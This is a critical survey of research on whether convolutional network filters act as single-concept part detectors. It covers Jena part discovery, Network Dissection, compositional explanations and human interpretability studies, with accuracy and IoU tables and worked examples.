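| 208 | Crown | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 208 | Forehead | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 208 | Beak | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 171 | Belly | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 171 | Left leg | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 171 | Right leg | 0.16 | 0.15 |
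| 73 | Left wing | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 73 | Right wing | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Back | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 54 | Tail | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The 15 parts share only five filters, and filter 208 is the best match for eight of them. Since each filter gives one location per photograph, the method returns the same point for the beak, both eyes and the throat. Their errors differ only because these parts lie at different distances from that point. Simon and colleagues conclude that the network can distinguish "larger bird body parts", and the table supports no stronger claim.

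Filter 208 also accounts for the whole advantage over part transfer. It is more accurate than part transfer for seven of the eight parts it locates, while part transfer is more accurate for all seven parts located by other filters.

An error of 0.33 for the tail is large. Always guessing the centre of the box would give an error of at most 0.5, because no point in a box is further from its centre than half the diagonal. The comparison doesn't include this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much filter 54 contributes.

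ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 59 kinds of bird, according to *The Application of Two-level Attention Models in Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2014), so AlexNet had already learned to tell many birds apart. The two tasks are therefore more alike than Simon and colleagues suggest when they call the result surprising because the network had learned "a completely different task". Training the network on a large collection does matter. When Simon and colleagues trained a network only on CUB200-2011, the average error was 0.36.

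They then used the predicted part locations to classify bird species. They cropped a square around each part, covering a tenth of the photograph's area, and ran it through the same network. A linear classifier received the features from these crops and from the whole photograph. Without a bounding box at test time, it identified 41.6% of the birds from the whole photographs alone and 60.2% when the predicted parts were added. With annotated part positions instead of predicted ones, it identified 60.6%.

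The classifier did nearly as well with the 15 predicted parts as with the 15 annotated ones, although the predictions mark at most five different places and their average error is a sixth of the box's diagonal. It didn't need precise locations because the squares are large enough that one centred on the throat will often include the beak and eyes. The small difference in performance is therefore not evidence of accurate localization.

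The variant that penalises locations outside the box reached 53.8% without choosing filters for particular parts, achieving about two thirds of the gain from selecting filters with part annotations.

### Constellations of filters

Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, removed the need for boxes as well. They used geometry to decide, without any annotated positions, which of AlexNet's 256 filters respond to the bird and which respond to leaves or branches. If several filters respond to parts of the same object, the locations of their responses keep roughly the same arrangement from one photograph to the next, while the location of a leaf relative to the bird changes.

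Each filter again contributes one location per photograph, this time the pixel with the largest absolute gradient. Simon and Rodner describe the arrangement of these locations with a star-shaped model. Each photograph has a root point that marks the object's position, and each selected filter has a fixed offset from that point. The arrangement differs between a bird seen from the front and one seen from the side, so the model has several views, each with its own filters and offsets. Nobody labels the root points or the views, so the procedure estimates them.

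For photograph i, filter p and view v, the model contains these quantities:

- μᵢₚ is the filter's location, and hᵢₚ is 1 if the filter responds at all and 0 otherwise. Both come directly from the network.
- aᵢ is the root point of the photograph.
- dᵥₚ is the offset of the filter in the view.
- sᵢᵥ is 1 if the photograph has the view. Each photograph has exactly one.
- bᵥₚ is 1 if the view uses the filter. Each view uses the same number of filters, ten in most of the experiments.

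The best model has the smallest total squared distance between where the filters are and where the model expects them:

Σᵢ Σᵥ Σₚ sᵢᵥ · bᵥₚ · hᵢₚ · ‖μᵢₚ − aᵢ − dᵥₚ‖²

No formula gives all the unknowns at once, but each is easy to calculate when the others are fixed. The procedure starts with the root points in the centres of the photographs and with random views and filters, and then repeats four updates:

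1. The offset dᵥₚ becomes the average of μᵢₚ − aᵢ over the photographs that have view v and in which filter p responds.
2. For each view, every filter gets an error, which is its sum of squared distances in the photographs with that view. The view keeps the ten filters with the smallest errors.
3. Each photograph gets the view that fits it best.
4. The root point aᵢ becomes the average of μᵢₚ − dᵥₚ over the selected filters that respond in the photograph. If one filter is at pixel 20 with an offset of −30, and another is at pixel 84 with an offset of +30, they suggest roots at 50 and 54, and the new root is at 52.

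The updates stop when the selection of filters no longer changes. The result depends on the random start, so Simon and Rodner run the procedure five times and keep the model with the smallest total. For each species, they learn a separate model with five views, and they then keep the ten filters that these models use most often.

The final count also corrects a weakness of the objective. A filter adds nothing to the sum for a photograph in which it doesn't respond, so a filter that almost never responds has a very small error and can easily be selected for a view. Such a filter drops out later if the count includes only photographs in which it responds.

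With a single view and the root halfway between head and tail, filter A from the earlier example is five units to one side of the root in two photographs and five units to the other side in the other two. Its average offset is zero, and its error is 4 · 25 = 100. With two views, the procedure can put the first two photographs in one view and the last two in the other. A then has one offset for the head and another for the tail, and its error is zero. The other filters don't prevent this split, because their arrangement is the same in both views.

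Simon and Rodner introduced views because the model needs them to handle changes in the object's orientation. A filter that responds only to heads is left of the root when the bird faces left and right of it when the bird faces right. But on its own, a mixed filter on birds facing one way produces the same locations as a pure head filter on birds facing both ways. The model only requires a filter to be consistent within a view, not to respond to one part everywhere.

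Zhang and colleagues describe Simon and Rodner's study as discovering objects in unlabelled images. "Unlabelled" must mean without annotated boxes or parts, since the method uses the species label of every training photograph. "Objects" describes one application well, where the filters only need to respond somewhere on the bird. Simon and Rodner generated many candidate boxes for each photograph, kept those that contained at least three of five predicted parts, and used the image regions inside them to train the network further on birds. This gave an accuracy of 67.97%, compared with 67.24% for training on the annotated boxes.

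### Random filters

To test whether the selection mattered, Simon and Rodner also chose filters at random and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They cut out two squares around each filter's location, one covering a fifth of the photograph and the other a sixteenth, and gave the features of all the squares and of the whole photograph to a linear classifier. The table shows the accuracy in percent. Caltech-256 contains images of everyday objects, and VGG19 is a deeper network than AlexNet.

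| Photographs | Network | No filters | Random filters | Selected filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 birds | AlexNet | 52.20 | 60.30 | 68.50 |
| CUB200-2011 birds | VGG19 | 71.94 | 79.44 | 81.01 |
| Stanford dogs | AlexNet | 55.90 | 63.29 | 68.61 |
| Oxford pets | AlexNet | 78.55 | 82.70 | 85.20 |
| Oxford pets | VGG19 | 88.76 | 90.42 | 91.60 |
| Oxford flowers | AlexNet | 90.35 | 90.32 | 91.74 |
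| Oxford flowers | VGG19 | 93.07 | 94.20 | 95.34 |
| Caltech-256 | AlexNet | 71.44 | 72.39 | 72.57 |

On the birds, random filters provide half the total improvement with AlexNet and more than four fifths with VGG19. Nobody had checked what these filters respond to, so an increase in accuracy can't show that the filters that produced it correspond to parts.

Magnification probably explains this. AlexNet shrinks every photograph to 227 pixels, so a small bird loses most of its detail. Cropping a square around a filter's location enlarges that piece of the photograph, and if late filters tend to respond to the main object, many of these crops will show the bird. A filter that responds to the head in one photograph and the tail in the next still provides a useful close-up both times.

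Some of the gain on birds might come from the features of an estimated box around the bird, which Simon and Rodner also added in this test. They repeated the experiment without the box in a later paper, and random filters still raised AlexNet's accuracy from 52.2% to 59.2%.

With AlexNet, selecting filters improves the accuracy on birds by another 8.2 percentage points over random filters. This may be because selection removes filters that respond to the background, or because it favours filters that consistently respond to the same part. The second would help because the classifier receives the features in a fixed order. If the third set of features always comes from a head, the classifier can learn what the heads of different species look like, but if it sometimes comes from a head and sometimes from a tail, the classifier has to use the same weights for both. Accuracy alone can't distinguish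 these explanations. That would require comparing where the selected filters respond with the locations of the annotated parts, as the 2014 study did.

The gain from selection is only 0.18 points on Caltech-256. Its categories have no parts in common, so the same ten filters can't be part detectors for all of them. Simon and Rodner write that the filters capture interesting points on many kinds of object and don't necessarily detect a specific part of a specific object.

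In *The whole is more than its parts?* (2020), Simon, Rodner and colleagues compared random and selected filters more closely. Using VGG and one square per filter, they raised accuracy on birds from 71.9% to 77.7% with the single best filter, while ten random filters reached only 76.6%. So filters differ greatly, and the constellation model finds good ones.

The same paper adds a comparison with annotated parts and a newer network, ResNet-50:

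| Accuracy on CUB200-2011 (%) | AlexNet | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parts | 52.2 | 71.9 | 80.4 |
| Random filters | 59.2 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| Selected filters | 68.5 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Annotated parts | 76.0 | 82.0 | 86.1 |
| α-pooling | 75.1 | 86.1 | 86.5 |

With VGG, selected filters come within 0.6 points of annotated parts, but random filters are only 3.4 points below them, so this test could hardly distinguish pure filters from mixed ones. Simon and colleagues read too much into the numbers when they take them as a sign that VGG's parts are "very pure" and that the assumption that filters act as part detectors fits VGG best. In AlexNet, where random filters are 16.8 points below annotated parts, selected filters close just over half of the gap.

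Work on other kinds of discovered parts supports this. Tang, Wertheimer and Hariharan (2020), in *Revisiting Pose-Normalization for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Recognition*, studied how to recognise new species from a few photographs of each. Without annotations, their system discovered parts that were good for classification, but it placed them inconsistently. Tang and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency could explain why such parts do worse than human-defined parts.

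### Grouping filters

Xiao and colleagues also wanted to find parts without annotations, but they used groups of filters as detectors. They first ran a network trained on ImageNet over several hundred candidate regions per photograph and kept about 40 that it scored as most likely to show a bird. They then trained a second network, similar to AlexNet, on these regions to classify bird species.

They noticed that some of this network's filters respond to heads and others to bodies. To separate these filters, they measured how similar the weights of each pair of conv4 filters are, then formed three groups with spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities. One group responded mostly to heads and another to bodies. In their experience, filters that respond to background noise also form their own group, which one can find by inspection and discard. To locate a part, they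 resized each candidate region to fit a conv4 filter's receptive field and had the filters in that part's group vote on it.

A vote is more robust than a single filter, since a few filters that also respond to something else will rarely change the outcome. Many filters can represent the same part, but each filter belongs to exactly one group, so a filter that responds to both heads and legs counts towards only one of them. Because the clustering compares weights, it may also separate two filters that both respond to heads but use different conv3 maps.

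On CUB200-2011, the network reached 58.8% accuracy without selecting regions. Accuracy rose to 67.6% with regions that show the bird, 64.9% with regions that show its parts, and 69.7% with both. Adding the parts to the whole-bird regions therefore improved accuracy by 2.1 points, but by only 1.0 with features from a VGG network. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weaker result for parts alone to ambiguities in detecting them. They suggest using filters from several layers, because the same part can be large in one photograph and small in another.

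The grouped filters do slightly better than the Jena results with AlexNet (69.7% against 68.5%) and worse with VGG (77.9% against 81.0%). These figures don't show which way of finding parts is better. Simon and Rodner report that Xiao and colleagues confirmed training their network on a much larger set of bird photographs from ImageNet.

### Matching parts without locating them

The method in the last row of the 2020 table doesn't look for parts. A bird's pose is a problem for a classifier because the head may be anywhere in the photograph. Simon and colleagues use the term "explicit pose normalization" for finding the head first and then describing it. They show that some networks achieve a similar effect implicitly, through the way they combine responses from different positions.

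Let yₗ be the list of all the filters' responses at position l of one photograph, and y′ₘ the same for position m of another. Suppose a network averages these lists over all positions before a linear classifier. How similar the classifier finds the two photographs then depends on the sum

Σₗ Σₘ ⟨yₗ, y′ₘ⟩

where the brackets stand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum compares every position in one photograph with every position in the other. A head matches another head wherever the two are, and the largest terms contribute most.

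Simon and colleagues strengthen this effect with a number α, which the network learns during training. If all responses are positive or zero, the sum becomes

Σₗ Σₘ ⟨yₗ, y′ₘ⟩ · ⟨yₗ^(α−1), y′ₘ^(α−1)⟩

where each response in the second pair of brackets is raised to the power α − 1. For α = 1 the second factor is the same for every pair, which leaves the plain average. For α = 2 it equals the first factor, so the terms are squared. If one pair of positions has a product of 3 and another a product of 1, the first counts three times as much under averaging and nine times as much with α = 2. On the bird photographs, raising α from 1 to 2 increased the share of the decision that comes from comparing heads with heads from 11% to 42%. The share from comparing background with background fell from 33% to 5%.

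This α-pooling gave better results than selected filters with all three networks, and better results than annotated parts with VGG and ResNet-50. Comparing corresponding parts evidently helps a bird classifier, but no single filter has to identify them. If one filter responds to both heads and tails, the hundreds of other responses at the same position can still distinguish the two. But the method doesn't produce a list of part locations that a person could inspect. Simon and colleagues partly make up for this by showing which regions of the training photographs contributed most to a decision.

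### How well the charge fits

Zhang and colleagues, who later compared part detector discovery with their explanatory graph, cite both early Jena papers immediately before objecting to the single-concept assumption. A sentence in the 2014 paper supports Zhang and colleagues: "All elements of the same channel are sensitive to the same pattern". Simon and colleagues explain this with a one-layer network that has one filter for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges. They argue that every entry of a filter's map reacts to the same pattern because the filter uses the same weights everywhere. But shared weights guarantee only that the filter applies the same calculation at every position. A head and a tail can both produce a high value in that calculation, and an example about edges in a first layer can't rule this out for pool5.

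However, a pattern in this sense isn't necessarily a part. According to the same paper, parts and channels don't have to match one to one, because the network wasn't trained on parts. In its results, eight parts share filter 208. Simon and colleagues note that several filters can also relate to the same part, and they propose an iterative version of their method to handle this.

Simon and Rodner are more explicit in the conclusion of their 2015 paper, where they describe the current limitation as "the assumption that a single channel corresponds to a object part". They stated this objection three years before Zhang and colleagues published it, so the charge that such work ignored the problem is unfair to them.

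However, the criticism is largely correct as a description of the methods. Both keep only one location from a filter's response map for each photograph. They favour filters whose strongest response stays on roughly the same part, at least within a view, but they never examine the weaker peaks, where Zhang and colleagues expect to find the other parts.

Simon and Rodner suggest combining several filters to locate a part more accurately. This could also help when individual filters respond to more than one part. If one filter responds to heads and tails and another to heads and legs, a place where both respond strongly is probably a head.

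## Testing whether a filter responds to one concept

How much filters need such help depends on how many of them respond to several parts. To find out, researchers have to compare each filter's responses with labels for everything in the photographs, including things nobody expected it to respond to. A bird classifier's accuracy doesn't show how many parts a filter responds to, and neither does the location of the filter's strongest response.

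*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this comparison. It treats each filter as a program that outlines one kind of thing in photographs, and measures how well the filter's outlines match the ones people drew.

### Network Dissection

The method requires photographs with labels for individual pixels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole photographs.

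Scoring a filter takes five steps:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and collect the filter's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's responses exceed, counting every position in every photograph. Each filter gets its own threshold, so filters with generally large responses have no advantage.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring entries with weighted averages. Mark the pixels where the result exceeds the threshold.
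4. For each concept, calculate the IoU (overlap divided by combined area) of the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with the concept. The areas are totals over the whole collection, except for photographs without any labels of that type.
5. Name the filter after the concept with the highest IoU. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, count the filter as a detector for that concept.

The cut-off of 0.04 is harder to reach for large concepts than for small ones. If a concept covers 0.5% of all pixels, the same share as the filter's marked area, the filter passes when only 7.7% of its marked area lies on the concept, because 0.077/(1 + 1 − 0.077) = 0.04. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the filter needs 42%. A concept that covers more than 12.5% can't have a detector, because even a filter whose whole marked area lies on the concept scores less than 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. Bau and colleagues report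 that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Even an overlap of 7.7% is about 15 times what chance would produce, so the labels aren't arbitrary. When Bau and colleagues replaced one layer's filters with random mixtures of those filters, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

They also checked the labels against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. They started with names that people had given its filters and kept the filters whose names other raters confirmed. New raters then saw 15 highlighted images per filter and judged whether the automatic label described most of them. A longer version of the study, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, adds the types of concept:

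| Layer | Filters with a confirmed name | Colours and textures | Objects | Parts | Materials and scenes | Raters accept human name | Raters accept automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 0 | 6 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 13 | 17 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 17 | 23 | 82% | 59% |
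| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 16 | 29 | 91% | 71% |

In conv5, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of the 194 named filters, or about 138 of the layer's 256 filters. Some labels failed because the vocabulary lacked the right term. People called one conv4 filter "horizontal lines", but Broden has no such label, so the method named it "crosswalk".

To compare networks, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that have at least one detector in the last convolutional layer, so 15 filters for buildings count once. ResNet has the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG has the most relative to the number of filters in the layer. Training on scenes produces more detectors than training on ImageNet's objects.

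The longer study also covers 12 networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or by predicting a scene's sounds. These networks have many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs has almost no colour detectors, since its input contains no colour.

Further training can change what a filter detects. When the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 filters kept their label. One filter that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog filters came to detect horses and cows.

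Bau and colleagues (2020) found that filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier match 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Filters two layers earlier match only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts, so a slightly earlier layer may be better for finding part detectors. These counts use the top 1% of responses and a larger vocabulary, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2017 results.

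### Responses below the threshold

Network Dissection uses more of a filter's responses than a set of 60 images does, but it still discards all but the strongest 0.5%. Suppose a filter is applied at a million positions across a collection of photographs. The threshold keeps the 5,000 strongest responses, which are all on horses' heads. The filter also responds more weakly at 45,000 other positions, all on necks. The method would label the filter "head", although 90% of its responses are to necks.

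The score doesn't reveal the problem either. If heads and necks each cover 50,000 positions, the IoU for "head" is 5,000/50,000 = 0.10, well above the cut-off. A filter that responded only at those 5,000 positions would get the same score. If the threshold kept the top 5%, the IoU would be 5,000/95,000 = 0.05 for "head" and 45,000/55,000 = 0.82 for "neck", so the same filter would be labelled a neck detector.

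Gale and colleagues measured a similar gap in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Of the 60 images that most strongly activate one unit in that layer, 59 show monarch butterflies. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the dataset, and 72 monarch images don't activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above that threshold show something else.

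Gale and colleagues examined filters as well as entries of a fully connected layer, choosing those with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. Buses made up less than 75% of the 60 ImageNet images that activated each filter most strongly, and at least one filter had no buses among its 60. Broden and ImageNet contain different kinds of photographs, which may account for part of the disagreement. Even so, none of these filters would reliably find buses in new photographs.

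### How many filters detect parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, included the weak responses. They tested an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects, using PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which annotators outlined 105 parts of 16 object classes. They counted every peak in a filter's map as a detection, however low, and used its height as the confidence. A detection was correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the box around a real part.

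This is a harder test than Network Dissection, but it doesn't fully test the claim that all of a filter's responses share one concept. If a filter finds every head and its peaks on heads are all higher than its peaks on necks, the false alarms on necks rank last and don't reduce its average precision.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested the filters under very favorable conditions. They used photographs from the network's own training set and cropped each one around the object. For each filter-part pair, they also fitted a regression that moved and resized the filter's receptive field to match the part. The best conv5 filters for each part had a mean average precision of 19.0% with the regression and only 6.1% without it.

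They also looked for combinations of filters, pooling the detections of all the filters in a set. A genetic algorithm chose the sets. It started with 200 random selections and repeatedly recombined the ones with the highest average precision, for 100 rounds. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

| Part | Best conv1 filter | Best conv5 filter | Best conv5 combination | Filters in combination |
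|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Aeroplane body | 17.7 | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Cow's head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Horse leg | 6.3 | 23.4 | 33.0 | 14 |
| Cat's eye | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Mean of 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

With this help, one filter in the conv1 column reaches 48.7% for horse torsos, even though a conv1 filter responds to an edge or a colour in a window 11 pixels wide and can't recognise a torso. The torso fills much of the cropped photograph, so a large box near the middle is often correct. High scores for large parts are therefore weak evidence that a filter detects parts. The results for heads are more convincing because conv1 filters do badly on heads.

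Combining filters adds 5.2 points on average. Pooling all 256 filters gives only 9.2%, because most of them add false alarms. Pooling the individually best filters for each part gives 18.8%, slightly less than the single best filter, since these filters tend to find the same examples. Pooling can only add detections, so it doesn't test Simon and Rodner's idea of looking for places where several filters respond together.

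Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as having a detector if its best combination of filters exceeds 30%, and 34 of the 105 parts meet this threshold. For 71 parts, a combination finds more than half of the examples if we ignore false alarms. So for many parts, the filters respond to most examples but also to many other things.

### Judging filters one class at a time

PASCAL-Part has no labels for many parts, such as door handles, so a filter might detect a part that the test doesn't cover. In a second experiment, people therefore judged what each of the 256 conv5 filters responds to. For each filter and each of 16 object classes, an annotator saw the ten photographs of that class to which the filter responded most strongly. The annotator decided whether the highlighted areas showed the same concept in at least seven of them and, if so, whether it was a part, background or something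 else. The experiment was meant to separate true part detectors from filters that respond to various structures and only sometimes to a part.

On average, 7% of the filters detected a part of a given class, 3% detected background such as grass, and 10% detected something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. The annotators found no common concept for 78% of the filters.

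The 78% is a share of filter-class pairs, so it doesn't mean that 78% of the filters are mixtures. Even a perfect wheel detector has nothing to detect when it is paired with the cat class. Testing each class separately can also miss a mixture. One filter responds to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, so it looks like a part detector within each class and can count as one three times.

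The judgements are also uncertain. Two annotators divided the classes between them, and each also annotated one of the other's classes. They agreed on 79% of the questions they shared, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call high. But if they had chosen answers at random in the proportions above, they would have agreed about 62% of the time, mostly because both would usually have answered that there was no common concept.

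By this test, 59 of the annotated parts have a detector, compared with 34 by average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of images, since a filter can respond consistently in the ten photographs that activate it most and still respond to other things in other photographs.

Filters may also look like part detectors to casual observers because those observers look mainly at the most useful filters. On average, only nine filters contribute substantially to the score of a given class, and 40% of those nine detect parts, compared with 7% of filters in the layer as a whole. Removing the nine lowers the class's score, initially 69.2, by 48.6 points, while removing the other 247 or so lowers it by 28.8.

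### Labels made of logical formulas

A single label can't describe a filter that responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore extends Network Dissection to formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This formula covers pixels labeled "water" or "river" that aren't also labeled "blue", and its IoU is calculated the same way as for a single label.

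There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search begins with the ten best single concepts for a filter and combines each with every other concept, using AND, OR and NOT. It keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU and repeats the process until the formulas reach a length of ten concepts. This search can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas it builds on score badly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* addresses this problem.

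 This 2025 study splits the overlap between filter and formula into the positions that one concept covers and those that several cover.

Mu and Andreas applied their method to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, again using the top 0.5% of responses. Network Dissection labels one of these filters "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raises the IoU to 0.12, and a ten-concept formula raises it to 0.17. The longer formula includes volleyball courts, tennis courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields, so the filter seems to detect most kinds of sports grounds. Across all filters, the mean IoU rises from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

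Part of such a gain can occur even if the filter marks few of the added concept's pixels. Let *I* be the number of pixels in the overlap and *U* the number in the union. Adding a concept with OR brings in *a* new pixels that the filter marks and *b* that it doesn't, so the new IoU is (*I* + *a*)/(*U* + *b*). This is larger than *I*/*U* whenever *a*/*b* is larger than *I*/*U*. At an IoU of 0.059, the filter needs to mark only about one in 18 of the new pixels for the IoU to rise. By chance, it would mark one in 200, so the added concept has some connection with the filter, but the connection can be weak, and a concept's presence in the formula isn't good evidence that the filter detects it.

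### A mixture or a missing word

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the filters and their formulas. They judged that 88 respond to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 40, or 31%, are polysemantic, which means that they respond to unrelated things. The 88 fall into three groups:

- 50 have formulas whose words are related, such as different kinds of tower.
- 28 have formulas whose words are unrelated, although the images look alike.
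- 10 detect a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

The group of 28 filters is difficult to classify. One of them has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas observe that all three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, so the filter may encode one concept despite its mixed formula. If one doubts such explanations and counts all 28 filters as polysemantic, the polysemantic share rises from 31% to 53%.

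One way to decide whether a filter responds to a single concept is to test the proposed concept on new images. A filter for vertical rails should respond to fences and prison bars but not to a cradle with solid sides. A filter that mixes cradles, buses and fire escapes should respond to the solid-sided cradle but not to the fences or prison bars. The same test could apply to the filter for wheels, legs and paws, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest may respond to some common feature that people don't notice. If that feature is the place where an object touches the ground, the filter should respond less to the wheels of a bicycle hanging on a wall.

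Whether a filter encodes one concept often makes no difference for pattern retrieval. A filter that detects only vertical rails encodes a single concept, but it is no better at finding cradles than a filter that responds to a mixture of concepts. A filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse can't distinguish them, even if a single word covers both.

### Formulas for weaker responses

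In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) look for formulas over the whole range of a filter's responses. They divide the responses above zero into five ranges with k-means clustering, which groups similar values, and find the best three-concept formula for each range. They estimate each formula's IoU from the sizes and positions of its concepts, and calculate it exactly only for promising candidates. This cuts the time per filter from over an hour to under two minutes.

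On the last layer of a ResNet-18, the mean IoU is 0.05 for single concepts, 0.08 for one formula per filter, and 0.15 for the five formulas. The average hides large differences between the ranges:

| Range of responses | Mean IoU | Filters with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

A default label is a formula such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which the method also produces for untrained networks. These labels score well because they cover large areas. If a label and a filter's marked area are unrelated and each cover half of all pixels, they overlap on a quarter of the pixels and together cover three quarters, which gives an IoU of 0.33. The increase from 0.08 to 0.15 therefore comes mostly from the lowest ranges. In the highest range, which includes the responses that Mu and Andreas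 used, the IoU is 0.09.

The labels for the upper ranges are more informative. One filter responds to streets in all of them, in increasingly specific settings as its response increases. Another responds to windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 filters and found that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the top of the range. They warn that these judgements are subjective and only indicative.

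The 85% may also include filters that respond to only one concept. Responses fall off gradually around a peak, and enlarging the map smooths the transition, so a strong response to a head has a ring of medium responses around it. La Rosa and colleagues observe that lower ranges often cover the area around the object that the higher ranges detect. A formula with "neck" in a medium range could therefore come from a second peak on the neck or from the edge of the peak on the head. Treating each peak separately, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues do, avoids this ambiguity. A ring of medium responses can hardly explain the filter for windmills and closets, though, since these rarely occur side by side.

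### Predicting responses without names

Both kinds of label require photographs with outlined concepts, as *CoSy* (2024) points out. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measures, without labels, whether people can predict a filter's response from examples. A participant sees nine images that excite the filter strongly and nine that excite it least, then decides which of two further images excites it more. The filter's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

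More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 filters and similar components in nine networks. When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, and half of those guesses were right, they knew the answer in about 60% of cases.

Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from larger networks, even though these could in principle reserve more filters for single features. The networks they tested ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The newest designs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

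The scores of about 80% come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two images are among those that excite the filter most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance drops sharply when the images are less extreme. Participants can also score highly when a filter responds to more than one concept. If the nine examples for a horse filter include both heads and necks, a participant can answer every question correctly by recognising either one.

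Artificial images, which a program generates to excite a filter as much as possible, helped participants less than photographs did in every network. In a separate experiment, Gale and colleagues showed people 100 generated images for each conv5 filter of AlexNet and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for only 4.3% of the filters. This question is stricter, because a filter that responds consistently to a colour or texture still fails it.

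### Testing the measures themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 19 ways of scoring neuron explanations into one mathematical framework and applies two simple tests to them. A useful score should fall when one removes some of a concept's correct labels, and also when one adds wrong ones. Many common measures fail at least one test, including those that use only the inputs that produce the strongest responses.

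The share of a filter's strongest responses that a label describes is a poor measure because it does not penalise labels that are too broad. All of the horse filter's 5,000 strongest responses lie on heads, so "head" describes 100% of them, but so does "animal". The difference between a filter's mean response to the concept and its mean response to everything else also fails as a measure. If half of the head labels disappear at random, the mean response to the remaining heads stays about the same, and so does the score.

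In the example, adding wrong labels lowers the IoU more than removing correct ones. Heads cover 50,000 positions, and the IoU is 0.10. Adding 50,000 wrong labels elsewhere halves it to 0.05. Removing half of the correct labels leaves 2,500 positions in the overlap and 27,500 in the union, so the IoU falls only to 0.09. With a threshold as high as Network Dissection's, the score hardly depends on whether the labels cover all the heads or half of them. The 45,000 responses to necks would still be left out after either change, because including them requires a lower threshold.

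## Why filters in high layers mix patterns

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the class scores are. The loss has no term for what a single filter responds to. Suppose one network has two filters, one for horses' heads and one for horses' necks, and adds their responses to get the score for "horse". A second network has a single filter whose response equals that sum. Both networks give every photograph the same horse score, so their loss is the same, but the second network has a filter free to detect something else.

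A filter can mix patterns without harming predictions when the patterns are parts of one object. A filter that responds to both horses' heads and car wheels, however, would raise the horse score of every car unless other filters corrected the error. Training therefore discourages such a mixture only to the extent that it harms predictions.

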